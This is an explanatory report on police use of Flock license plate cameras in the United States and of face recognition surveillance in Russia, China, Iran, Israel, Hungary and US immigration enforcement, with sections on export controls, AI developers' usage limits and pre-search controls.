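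The sergeant's report gives the sheriff some support. He wrote that officers at the house had told him there was a large amount of blood, and that he was worried about the woman and her children. But he had not been at the house, and he wrote the report almost a month after the search, when the story was already national news. The detective who had been there did not mention blood. The sergeant did not explain why he had given the abortion as his reason for the search. The sergeant may well have been worried about her, but Flock's claim that she was never under criminal investigation is hard to reconcile with deputies asking prosecutors whether they could charge her.

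Her partner's call had led deputies to search cameras across the country for her, and the search showed that her car had been in Dallas. About a week later she went to the sheriff's office to report that he had choked her and put a gun to her head less than an hour after the abortion. Officers questioned her about the abortion and looked through her text messages before they learned why she had come. Prosecutors charged the partner in connection with the assault and did not charge her.

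### Searches for immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations, had no contract with Flock in May 2025, but local officers were searching Flock's cameras on its behalf. The police in Danville, Illinois, released a log of every outside search of their cameras. According to 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, it contained more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. Some officers described these searches as informal favours. Searches that mentioned ICE took place under both the Biden and Trump administrations, but every search that gave "immigration" as its reason came after Trump took office in January 2025.

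The University of Washington researchers studied logs from their own state, where the law bars police from using local resources for civil immigration enforcement. A user at the Yakima County sheriff's office twice searched 89 networks with "ICE" as the reason, which the researchers considered almost certainly illegal. Federal agents also emailed police mailing lists to ask for searches, and officers from several departments ran them. In Spokane County, federal and out-of-state agencies ran more than 1,000 immigration searches in the first half of 2025 and gave only "ICE" as the reason for over 700, according to RANGE Media's *'Alien.' 'Ice pick-up.' 'immigration violation.'* (2025).

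Between May and August 2025, the Border Patrol, a federal agency, directly searched the records of at least 17 Washington agencies, ten of which had not explicitly authorised it. The researchers could not tell whether those ten had ticked the National Lookup box or whether Flock had given the Border Patrol access some other way. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* found that the Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection, had searched more than 80,000 cameras across the country. Flock admitted that it had "communicated poorly", paused its federal trials and said it would leave federal agencies out of statewide and nationwide searches.

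Even without direct access to Flock cameras, ICE can get their data through local police. In August 2025 Florida enrolled nearly 800 officers of its wildlife agency in a federal programme that gives local police some immigration powers. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* describes the searches that followed. *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 police departments assist ICE, which can include sharing Flock data. Such help is legal in many states, and supporters of stricter enforcement would call it good police work. The conflict arises when officers search cameras in a state that forbids it.

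A department can also help ICE without running a search. The FBI distributes hot lists to local police by topic, such as stolen vehicles and missing people. Only ICE can add entries to the "Immigration Violator" list, which includes plates linked to warrants that ICE agents issue without a judge. A department that selects this list gets an alert when a listed car passes a camera. ICE gets no alert, but an officer can call the agency or stop the car. Maass (2026), in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*, found that police in Sparks, Nevada, used the list although their website named immigration enforcement as a prohibited use. Only 13 agencies had answered EFF's requests when he wrote, too few to show how common this is.

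Immigration searches seem to make up a small share of the total. In the Texas state police data for June 2026, officers entered immigration-related details for 111 searches, about one in 5,500. The true number could be much higher, because officers had known for a year that reporters were reading the logs. In EFF's national data from 2025, officers gave only a vague reason, such as "investigation", for about 20 percent of searches.

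### Protesters, Romani people and schoolchildren

That national data covers more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. EFF (2025) found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38 of them, on dates that matched protests against deportations and for a detained pro-Palestinian activist. In Tempe, Arizona, officers searched 425 networks in connection with a "No Kings" protest against the Trump administration, apparently for any red vehicle on the road in a certain period. Delaware State Police ran nine searches about an animal rights group, Direct Action Everywhere.

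EFF acknowledges that some of these searches may have concerned real crimes, and a few were meant to protect protesters. Police in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 after a tip that someone planned to cause harm at the protests. The Border Patrol searched seven times for a driver who had raised his middle finger at its vehicles, but he had also allegedly braked in front of one, and prosecutors charged him in federal court. In most cases, though, the officer named no crime, so the log doesn't show whether the search was for a suspect or a protest participant. Flock itself has presented protests as a use for its products. 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* reports that a presenter in a company webinar asked police to imagine commanding the response to a No Kings protest with cameras, drones and plate readers on one screen.

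EFF found in logs from June 2024 to October 2025 that more than 80 agencies had referred to Romani people in their stated reasons for searches. Officers typed "roma" or an old slur, sometimes with a word such as "scam" and often without naming a crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, used the slur six times with Convoy Analysis, a feature that finds cars travelling together. A department in Illinois said that its two dozen searches were part of one fraud investigation, but agreed that the wording was wrong. Fairfax County, Virginia, ran more than 150 of the searches and defended the terms as labels that other agencies had already given the cases. Both explanations are plausible for individual searches, but they also mean that police were recording ethnicity as if it were a type of crime. The searches covered cameras belonging to thousands of departments, none of which appears to have objected.

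Other searches had little to do with crime. Between January 2025 and March 2026, school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 license plate searches to check whether pupils lived in the district. These made up over half of all their plate searches, and some covered more than 5,800 networks. The school system defended the searches as a way to stop families lying about their address. EFF also found that some agencies had searched plates for job background checks and that 26 had done so over noise complaints.

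### When a town's limits fail

Pflugerville, a city of about 68,000 people near Austin, Texas, had 28 Flock cameras and a policy of sharing data only with approved agencies. In August 2026, a resident published records showing that, in six months, 459 outside organisations had run nearly 1.6 million searches that included the city's cameras. The city said it had authorised only 83 agencies, and its own police had run 5,078 searches, according to Tech Brew's *How 1 town's Flock data reached 459 agencies*.

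A city investigation found that staff had correctly set the system to block statewide and national sharing. Council member Jonathan Coffman wrote that "it happened anyway," according to FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas*. The city said Flock told the police that a bug had let Pflugerville's records appear in national searches. Flock's monthly reports to the department showed only searches by its own officers and authorised agencies, so a police chief checking them would not have seen the problem. Most of the 1.6 million searches were presumably national ones that covered Pflugerville and thousands of other places, and the figure doesn't show how many returned a car in Pflugerville.

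The Texas state police told the Texas Tribune in July that only agencies with signed agreements could see its camera data. At the time, 206 Texas departments had agreements, but more than 2,800 agencies without one had searched the cameras in June. After the newspaper asked about these searches, the state police said that agencies without agreements had been able to look up only full plate numbers and would now lose all access.

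State laws have failed similarly. Illinois passed a law in 2023 that bars sharing plate data with police investigating out-of-state abortions or undocumented immigrants, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). Capitol News Illinois reported that Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias ordered an audit after the Johnson County search and concluded that Flock had broken state law by giving federal border officers access.

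California bars police from sending license plate data out of state. In October 2025, its attorney general sued the city of El Cajon, accusing its police of repeatedly sharing data with agencies in more than two dozen states, according to CalMatters (2025). The San Francisco police department's own audit found that its data had been searched 300 times for out-of-state and federal agencies, in violation of state law, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool* reported in June 2025 that Flock had stopped outside agencies from searching cameras in California, Illinois and Virginia through its national tool. Both the Illinois finding and the El Cajon lawsuit came after that change.

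Sharing camera data only within the state can prevent Border Patrol and immigration searches, but it doesn't always. Of the Washington agencies whose logs the university researchers examined, only three showed no searches by the Border Patrol and no immigration searches by other police. All three appeared to share only within the state. Renton and Prosser also listed no out-of-state or federal partners, but the Border Patrol searched their cameras anyway.

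### Filters by type of offence

In August 2026 Flock announced that it would let each customer choose the offences for which outside agencies may search its cameras. An outside officer has to state the purpose of the search, and the system leaves out the cameras of any town that has not allowed that purpose. A town could, for example, allow searches about stolen cars and violent crime but refuse those about immigration. Flock also said that every search would need a code from the department's case records.

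Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, said that the filters let towns use the system in a way "consistent with community values", Rankin and Lauer reported. He had argued since 2025 that sharing is a local decision, not the company's. The filters strengthen that argument because a town can now help another department with a murder case without also helping it with a deportation.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objects that a filter on police camera searches depends on the reason the searcher gives. Its *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* reports that Flock introduced a tool in June 2025 to block searches with impermissible reasons, such as abortion in Illinois. Officers soon found that they could get through by entering "investigation" or even "hehehe". Flock then replaced the text box with a menu, which the ACLU says simply gave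 officers a list of acceptable answers.

The objection applies to officers who want to hide their purpose, but many of the officers in these logs did not. They typed "ICE" or "protest" because nobody had told them not to, and a filter would stop searches like those, at least until officers learned which answers worked. Ambiguous cases are harder to filter. The Johnson County case was officially a death investigation, so the sergeant could have truthfully chosen a category of that kind. The filters also cover only outside agencies, so a town's own officers can still search its cameras on ICE's behalf, and the filters rely on software that failed to apply Pflugerville's settings.

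### Towns that switched their cameras off

Pflugerville's council voted unanimously to end its contract and had the cameras covered. The police chief, Willie Richards, called plate readers a valuable tool but said the department had lost confidence in Flock's ability to meet its privacy standards. The Los Angeles police had dropped Flock the month before, according to *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026).

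Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, California, has the fullest count of cities and counties that have dropped Flock. It recorded 214 between 2021 and August 30, 2026, including 90 in that final August, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). DeFlock's lower count of more than 50 covers only January to mid-August. The 214 cancellations equal less than 4 percent of the more than 6,000 communities where Flock operates. In November, San Diego's council also voted unanimously to shut off its cameras, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026).

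State governments have pushed some cities to stop using license plate cameras. On August 27 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, blocked state agencies from spending money on Flock cameras. Within about a week Dallas said it would shut down 321 cameras that state grants had paid for, and El Paso said it would stop using all 150 of its cameras. Florida ordered plate readers off its state highways. These decisions don't show that the cities themselves had turned against the cameras.

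A town that cancels its camera program stops adding to the shared records, but its residents still drive through places that have kept their cameras. Someone who lives in Pflugerville and works in Round Rock passes some of Round Rock's 43 cameras, and the Pflugerville council has no say over who searches their records.

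## Governments that track critics, protesters and minorities

Governments that use cameras against critics, protesters or minorities mostly follow the same steps. Officials draw up a list of people, software recognises someone on it in camera footage and alerts the police, and officers stop the person or visit them at home. Police catch car thieves the same way, so the abuse lies in whom officials put on the list. The officers who act on the alerts are usually following orders.

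In May 2022 Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, stood alone in central Moscow with a poster against the war in Ukraine. Just over a week later, police stopped him as he entered the metro on his way to a protest. They told him that the metro's face recognition system had flagged him because of his political activism. They released him without charge after a few hours, then detained him again on his way home. Police also detained him in the metro in three other months that year and twice went to his home to warn him against protesting, according to Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, a March 2023 investigation.

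A single photograph can be enough to put someone on a watchlist. Police stopped Ivanov, a reporter for the Russian outlet SOTA, as soon as he entered the Moscow metro. He told the International Press Institute (IPI) that the officers did not know why they were detaining him, only that the metro's system, Sfera, had flagged him. Officers who do not know the reason for an alert cannot judge whether it is fair. SOTA then realised that the picture Sfera had matched came from its own Telegram channel and showed Ivanov after an earlier detention, when he had been covering an anti-war demonstration.

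### The Moscow metro

Russia's use of face recognition against protesters is unusually well documented because much of the evidence comes from its own courts. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that cameras played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. Police made those arrests after demonstrations, but after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, they also began stopping people on their way to protests or on days when a protest seemed likely.

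OVD-Info, an independent group that monitors repression in Russia, counted at least 141 of these preventive detentions in 2022. More than half were on two public holidays. Reuters reported 37 on May 9, when Russia celebrates victory in the Second World War, and 43 on June 12, its national day. By August 2023, OVD-Info knew of at least 595 cases in which the authorities had used face recognition against dissenters.

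Reuters also interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in metro stations. All but one had understood from officers that face recognition had flagged them. Police held them for 10 minutes to 18 hours, and at least 12 signed a paper promising not to protest or acknowledging a warning. Sergei Pinchuk, a courier, told Reuters that police had about ten photographs of him on a handheld device, all apparently from metro cameras on different dates. If he was right, the system was keeping a history of his journeys as well as alerting police.

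Police and judges wrote the court records for their own purposes, so they are hard to dismiss as propaganda. But the records cover only people who went to court, and none of the 29 was charged with anything. The count of 141 includes only detainees who contacted a monitoring group or whom the group found, so it is probably too low.

Police have since used the metro cameras on people who had not protested. In October 2025 the rights group Civil Alliance of Russia said police had detained a 19-year-old client who was contesting his conscription in court, and had taken him to a conscription centre where about 20 other young men were reportedly in the same position, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025). The group is the only source for that account. In August 2026 Russia's interior ministry announced that a metro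 raid had caught about 140 foreigners who were on an official register and in the country unlawfully, Radio Azattyq reported. The ministry credited the "newest technology", which the Russian weekly Аргументы Недели identified as face recognition.

Officials defend the cameras as a way of catching criminals. Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said in August 2026 that face recognition had found more than 30,000 criminals, according to the state broadcaster Вести.ru. He also said that car thefts, robberies and burglaries had fallen to a small fraction of their earlier level, though he gave most of the credit to the police. Outsiders cannot check the 30,000 figure, and nobody has published how many of those found were wanted for serious crimes. Many residents seem to accept the officials' argument. In 2020 the independent pollster Levada found that about half of Muscovites approved of the technology.

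The system also makes mistakes. *Russia: Broad Facial Recognition Use Undermines Rights* describes how police detained Sergey Mezhuyev in the metro in 2020 after the system confused him with someone on the wanted list. Officers searched and fingerprinted him even though they acknowledged the error. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia over another metro passenger, the lone protester Nikolay Glukhin, but Russia had already left the court's system.

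### Moscow's camera records for sale

In 2019, while Moscow was building its surveillance network, the journalist Andrey Kaganskikh found that police and government officials were offering access to the cameras on the black market, according to Meduza's *As Moscow's facial recognition system activates, journalists find access to it* (2019). A buyer could get a link to one camera's live picture and its previous five days of footage for several thousand roubles, or a login to every camera in the city for 30,000 roubles (then $471).

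The following year Anna Kuznetsova, a 20-year-old volunteer for the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, tested the market by buying pictures of herself. She answered an advertisement on Telegram, paid 16,000 roubles (about $200) and sent a photograph of her face. Two days later the seller sent her 79 pictures of herself from the previous month, with times and addresses, Bacchi reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation in 2020. The pictures showed clearly where she lived and worked. The seller had not asked who she was or why she wanted the information.

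A test purchase like this is strong evidence that the service worked, what it cost and how long it took, but it does not show how many people bought such reports. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Expands Facial Recognition Despite Privacy Concerns* (2020) cites at least seven cases that year in which sellers had offered Moscow residents' data. A violent ex-husband in Moscow could buy a report for $200, whereas in the American cases he needed to be a police officer or know one.

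Authorities put two police officers under investigation after Kuznetsova went public. The city's technology department said illegal access was rare and a crime, and that it worked with the security forces to monitor the system. But no federal law explicitly governs how the Russian state uses face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers spotlight Russia's opaque facial recognition surveillance system*. The researchers it quotes believe this gap has helped the black market grow.

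### Xinjiang's policing platform

In Xinjiang, a region of western China where most of the 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live under heavy police control, police use software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). It gathers data from cameras, some with face recognition, from checkpoints, from devices that detect nearby phones, and from officials who visit people's homes. It then sends officers "missions" to investigate particular people.

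Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how the platform selects people for investigation. The group obtained a copy of the app that officials used and hired Cure53, a German security company, to reverse engineer it. Most of the rules it found were simple conditions. Officials were to investigate if someone other than the registered owner was driving a car, a household used more electricity than normal, or a phone dropped off the network. They also had to look out for 36 types of people, including those who had stopped using smartphones and those who had raised money for mosques "with enthusiasm". The platform drew up lists of people whom officials would consider for detention.

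Authorities then used cameras and checkpoints to enforce the results. A former detainee told Human Rights Watch that, a week after his release, an orange alarm went off as he entered a mall. Police took him to a station, and when he protested that they had already found him innocent, they advised him to avoid public places.

The app's code shows what its designers wanted officers to do, but not how often officers did it. Human Rights Watch examined a version from November 2017 and never logged in or saw real data. In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked government bulletins that include some figures. According to one, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to camps. China called the documents fabricated, but forgery is less likely because the app and the bulletins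 came to light separately and describe the same platform.

The platform depended on a lot of human work. Officials had sent 200,000 people from government bodies and state companies to visit and report on families, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were "tired and reddened" from keeping up with the platform's demands. Newer AI could remove much of that work. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, describes language models taking over the sifting of data in Chinese police command centres.

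### Tracking journalists in Henan, and what a tender proves

Much of what outsiders know about Chinese surveillance comes from tenders, the documents in which an agency describes what it wants to buy. In July 2021 police in Henan, a province of 99 million people, published a tender for a system to follow journalists, international students and other "suspicious people". They wanted 3,000 face recognition cameras that could recognise people in masks or glasses. They also wanted the system to sort journalists into red, yellow and green categories by risk. It would alert police when a listed journalist booked into a hotel, bought a ticket or crossed the provincial border, and officers were then to have the person "tailed and controlled".

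Neusoft, a Chinese technology company, won the contract in September for 5 million yuan ($782,000) and had two months to finish. That is about $260 per camera, so most of the money probably went to linking existing cameras and databases. Reuters could not establish whether the system was operating, and found no tender elsewhere in China that named journalists or foreigners as targets (*Chinese province targets journalists, foreign students with planned new surveillance system*, 2021).

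A tender is good evidence of what officials intend, because they write it to give suppliers accurate instructions, not to impress or reassure the public. An award adds a price and a company. Neither shows that the supplier delivered a working system or that police used it on anyone. In 2024 Hikvision announced that it was pulling out of five contracts in Xinjiang. ChinaFile analysed some 76,000 procurement notices and found buying on an unprecedented scale, but described the coordination of the equipment as "partial at best".

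Large collections of tenders are more useful for showing who buys what. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the American research group C4ADS, mapped purchases in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The main buyers in its records were public security bureaus, China's local police. They were acquiring AI tools that recognise people by their bodies or faces. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that the study drew on more than 300,000 records. The "Five Poisons" are groups the Communist Party treats as threats, including Uyghurs, Tibetans and democracy activists. Mongols are not among them, but Kondi also found extensive surveillance in Inner Mongolia.

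### Upgrading China's cameras with language models

Watchlists work poorly against people the police have never heard of. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, described China's older system as reactive and bad at working out the intentions of people who were not already under surveillance. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a Financial Times investigation, found that local police were buying systems meant to fix this. The systems let officers search footage with a written description, and raise alerts for behaviour such as erratic driving, a growing crowd or someone lingering by a bridge.

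The official reason for these systems is a series of violent attacks in public places. In 2024 China's public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, told police to upgrade their equipment and move towards predicting crime. Some alerts could save lives, since a person lingering by a bridge may be suicidal. But an alert for a growing crowd can flag either a dangerous crush or a peaceful protest, and the police decide which it is.

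Spending has been modest so far. The 12 tenders Olcott reviewed had budgets of just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district, whereas analysts estimate that the first generation of cameras cost 300 billion yuan to buy and install. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan province, set aside 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with video analysis, or about $760 each. To save money, many authorities are keeping their old cameras and replacing only the servers that collect the video, so residents cannot see that anything has changed. An industry executive said police in Hangzhou were already saving a lot of time.

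The evidence comes from contracts and interviews with people in the industry. Olcott names nobody whom the police found or detained through a text search, and gives no figures for how often the behaviour alerts are right.

### Iran's headscarf rules

Iran uses license plates to help enforce its headscarf law. In March 2025 the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran described a mobile app called Nazer that lets police and approved members of the public report a woman travelling without a headscarf. The user enters the plate, time and place. The system flags the vehicle to the police and texts its registered owner, who may not be the woman reported, warning that the authorities may impound the vehicle. The mission also reported the use of drones to watch for women without headscarves in public places, and of face recognition software at the entrance to a university in Tehran.

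Iran has not let the mission into the country, so it relied on testimony and documents gathered from outside. Car owners who receive warnings by text message can show them to investigators. Claims about face recognition are harder to confirm, because a woman who receives a summons seldom learns how the authorities identified her.

During protests in December 2025, the Iranian government installed new cameras to monitor the crowds, The Irish Times reported, citing a person familiar with the situation. According to a regional official, Israel hacked the new cameras in real time and used them to learn who belonged to the Basij, a paramilitary force that helps put down protests. When the Basij set up checkpoints during the war in March 2026, Israel could identify them even though many had stopped wearing their usual jackets.

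Other governments have noticed the danger. Russia shut down parts of the surveillance system that protects Vladimir Putin until engineers had tried to seal it off from the internet, but it left on the nearly 300,000 cameras that watch ordinary Muscovites.

### Israel's face recognition of Palestinians

In May 2023, Amnesty International reported that the Israeli military uses a facial recognition system called Red Wolf at some checkpoints in the West Bank city of Hebron. The system scans Palestinians' faces, compares them with databases that hold only Palestinians, and adds any new faces to them. Residents do not consent to this, and those who live behind the checkpoints cannot avoid them. Amnesty drew on interviews with residents and on soldiers' testimony collected by Breaking the Silence, an Israeli veterans' group. Soldiers can reliably describe how the system works on screen, but would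 not know what happens to the data afterwards.

In March 2024 The New York Times reported that the Israeli military was using face recognition in Gaza, at first to look for hostages and later to find people with ties to Hamas. Israeli intelligence officers told the newspaper that the system had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. The military said it carries out necessary security operations and tries to minimise harm to uninvolved people. The officers' account carries weight because they were describing faults in their own side's system, but it is hard to check because they were anonymous.

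Israeli companies now sell video search to other governments. Conntour was founded in Tel Aviv in 2024, according to Calcalist, and its customers include Singapore's home affairs ministry and Israeli intelligence.

### Disputed uses in Hungary and the United States

Hungary's parliament passed a law in March 2025 that let police ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attendees could be fined up to 200,000 forints, about €500. The government said it was protecting children from content that promotes homosexuality. Critics said the law punishes peaceful assembly and that using face recognition for such a minor offence breaks European Union rules.

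The Budapest march went ahead in June 2025 with a record crowd of well over 100,000, and police said the next month that they would not pursue participants. Hungary had the legal power and the technology but did not use them on the crowd. Such a threat can still keep people at home, though there is little sign that it did in Budapest.

In the United States, immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by pointing a phone at their faces. 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025. It compares the picture with government databases holding some 200 million images. According to an internal document that 404 Media obtained later, people cannot refuse the scan, and the government may keep the photographs for 15 years, including those of American citizens. Biometric Update reported that agents were increasingly using the app on protesters, and that its technology came from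 the Japanese company NEC.

Customs and Border Protection, which developed the app, says it helps agents gather information and that they must consider all the circumstances before deciding on someone's immigration status. But Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said officials had told his committee that a match was "definitive" and that an agent could disregard a birth certificate. The difference matters because the app makes mistakes. In one court case, an official testified that it had returned two different and incorrect names for the same woman. NEC achieved its very low error rate in official tests with good still photographs, and a picture taken on a phone during an arrest is often much worse.

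The internal document is strong evidence of the rules agents work under, and the testimony is strong evidence of at least one failure. Neither shows how often the app is wrong or how many of the people it scanned were protesters. The government has a legitimate need to identify people in its custody, but that need does not justify recording people who are watching an arrest or demonstrating against one.

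### Why internal controls do not help

Xinjiang's platform had many of the controls that reformers want for American license plate readers. Officers needed a superior's approval to open a person's full profile. The app recorded their location whenever they submitted a report, and supervisors could follow and score their work. But supervisors used these records to make sure officers carried out enough surveillance. Ethnic minority officials had extra reason to comply, since the authorities running the campaign also detained officials they considered disloyal.

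Human Rights Watch concluded that many, and perhaps all, of the practices in Xinjiang appeared to break Chinese law. That made no practical difference, because the Communist Party controls the courts, and the police ministry does not have to report its surveillance to other government agencies or the public. Residents have almost no way to find out what the police hold about them.

The Moscow authorities investigated the officers suspected of selling Kuznetsova's movements, because the sale broke their rules and embarrassed them. They had no such reason to punish the tracking of protesters, which served the government's own aims, and a Moscow court ruled in March 2020 that the city's face recognition did not violate residents' privacy. Hong Kong has promised that officers will review whatever its new system flags, but this safeguard has the same limit, because the reviewers work for the force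 that decides whom to look for.

### Sanctions and export controls

Foreign governments can try to cut off the supply of equipment for these systems. The United States put Hikvision on a trade blacklist in 2019 over its role in Xinjiang, so American companies need a licence to sell it parts. Seven years later, Kondi found that Hikvision and another blacklisted maker, Uniview, were still major suppliers of the equipment Chinese police were buying.

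One reason is that the blacklist names manufacturers, but the police often buy from other companies. China's three big telecommunications companies and other distributors win many of the contracts, and Kondi recommends measures aimed at them and at the police bureaus. Another reason is that China now makes most of what it needs. The AI chips in Hikvision's new cameras came from a Shanghai company, Fullhan, according to a person with direct knowledge. Hikvision gave up its five contracts in Xinjiang, reportedly because of unpaid bills.

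Russia depended more on foreign suppliers. At least three of the four companies behind Moscow's face recognition had used chips from the American firms Nvidia or Intel. Both firms said they stopped all shipments to Russia in March 2022, when the United States tightened its export rules, and that they cannot always know how customers use their products. Reuters found no suggestion that either firm had broken sanctions. An export ban does not disable chips that a country already has, and police first detained Chernyshov two months after the shipments stopped.

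The Moscow suppliers also had foreign help besides chips. TBIJ's *Online gig work is feeding Russia's surveillance machine* (2024) found that one of them, NTechLab, had hired online workers through the platform Toloka to label what a man walking past a camera was doing. Toloka said a Russian subsidiary of its then parent, Yandex, had handled this work and its European and American entities had not been paid for it. Some of the suppliers had also entered NIST's face recognition tests, and one won $40,000 from an American intelligence research agency. NIST said taking part was not a seal of approval.

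Controls on the most advanced chips could matter more in future. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has warned that China could greatly expand AI surveillance by 2028 if it catches up in computing power, The Decoder reported. A shortage of computing power may limit the use of large models to interpret millions of hours of video, but it would limit matching faces against a watchlist much less, because software can do that on one core of an ordinary processor.

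### AI developers' limits on surveillance

AI developers can also refuse to let customers use their models for surveillance. The US company Anthropic was willing to let the US military use its model Claude, but not for the mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The Defense Department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and a $200 million contract collapsed, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026).

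The department argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, and said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could combine them into a detailed account of anyone's life. The two sides disagreed largely about whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit. The research on location records supports Anthropic's technical point, since a few scattered sightings can identify a person. It does not show who should write the rule, and the department's supporters can fairly say that Congress should.

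The government then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it, and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it. On August 27, 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against these measures. She found that the label was not based on a credible threat and was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Her final order permanently blocks the measures but lets the Pentagon stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

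The ruling protects a company that refuses, but not the people the government wants to watch. Anthropic's condition also covered only Americans, so it would not have helped a foreign dissident.

OpenAI has published reports on ChatGPT accounts that it banned for seeking help with surveillance tools, including two cases in 2025 that did not involve searching video. In February it described users, apparently in China, who had asked ChatGPT to help debug and promote software for monitoring social media for protests in Western countries. In October it described a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people using transport bookings and police records.

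OpenAI banned these users, but it can report only what it detects, and it chooses which cases to publish. The protest-monitoring software also appeared to run on other companies' models, including one that anyone can download. Closing accounts cannot stop a police force that runs a downloaded model on its own computers or buys Hikvision cameras with a model built in.

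## Controls that apply before a search is run

To help prevent misuse, a police department can set requirements that officers must meet before they search camera records. An officer might need, roughly in this order, a personal account, a job that comes with access, a stated reason, a case number, a colleague's approval and a judge's warrant. American police usually search license plate records without a warrant, and until 2026 Flock let each department decide whether to require a case number.

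### Accounts and roles

An individual user account rarely stops an improper search, but it lets an auditor see who ran the search, provided nobody else uses the account. One officer now facing charges allegedly used a colleague's open session to search, so the log pointed to the colleague. In several other cases, local police gave their Flock passwords to federal agents, who used them for immigration searches, according to a letter to the company from Oregon senator Ron Wyden (2025).

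Since August 2026, Flock has required two-factor authentication from everyone who logs in, as its chief executive announced (Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). A borrowed password now works only if its owner also passes on the code each time. This does not protect a laptop that someone leaves logged in. Logging users out after a few idle minutes would help, but would annoy officers who work from a patrol car all day.

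Limiting access by role reduces the number of people who could misuse the system. Britain lets most staff search only the latest 90 days of plate records, and some American departments let only trained examiners run face searches. But departments have to keep these permissions up to date. The Institute for Justice lists an officer who could still search Flock while on leave after a fatal shooting, and again while suspended. Elsewhere, a sheriff's office is investigating a former deputy who allegedly used the system after leaving the job. A department could prevent both problems by connecting accounts to its personnel records, so that access ends on the day an officer's status changes. This is easier for a large force than for a town with six officers and no technical staff.

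Someone without access can also ask a friend who has it. In one Georgia sheriff's office, a deputy ran 10 searches for a co-worker who had no login, and resigned after the office found out. Roles also don't limit the administrator who assigns them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*, the police chief is also the Flock administrator in some towns, and some of the chiefs in the Washington Post's misuse cases had lost their jobs or faced charges. Langley hopes that mayors and city managers will press for regular audits or supervision by an outside police agency.

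### Reasons

Asking officers for a reason before a search makes them pause and leaves a record for auditors. In Norfolk, Virginia, the three most common reasons were "cj", "stolen" and "inv", which together accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and according to the Institute for Justice nobody noticed. Nationally, Wyden's office found that more than 14 percent of 11.4 million Flock searches over six months, or about 1.6 million, gave only the word "investigation", with no case number.

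Flock promised Wyden that its software would check the reasons officers entered and block out-of-state searches of Oregon's cameras for abortion or immigration cases. Officers could get past such filters by typing a vague reason. Wyden also found that a department could make its own officers choose from a menu of reasons, but could not control what officers elsewhere typed when they searched its cameras.

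The menu that has since replaced the text box uses the FBI's crime categories, according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason*. The menu prevents nonsense entries and makes searches easier to count by type, though officers can still pick a false reason.

The menu can also hide the real reason for a search, a drawback that has had less attention. The public learned about the search for the Texas woman because the sergeant typed that she had had an abortion, and about many immigration searches because officers typed "ICE". With a menu, the same officers would probably have picked an ordinary offence. Free text was a poor barrier but provided good evidence, and a system could keep both the menu and that evidence by requiring a category and a sentence of explanation.

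### Case numbers

A case number is harder to invent than a reason, because it should lead to a file with names, dates and an offence. An honest officer can enter one in a few seconds. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, may search only with a case number, warrant number, emergency-call number or other unique identifier, according to the City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*. Accepting emergency-call numbers lets officers search at the start of an incident, before anyone has opened a case.

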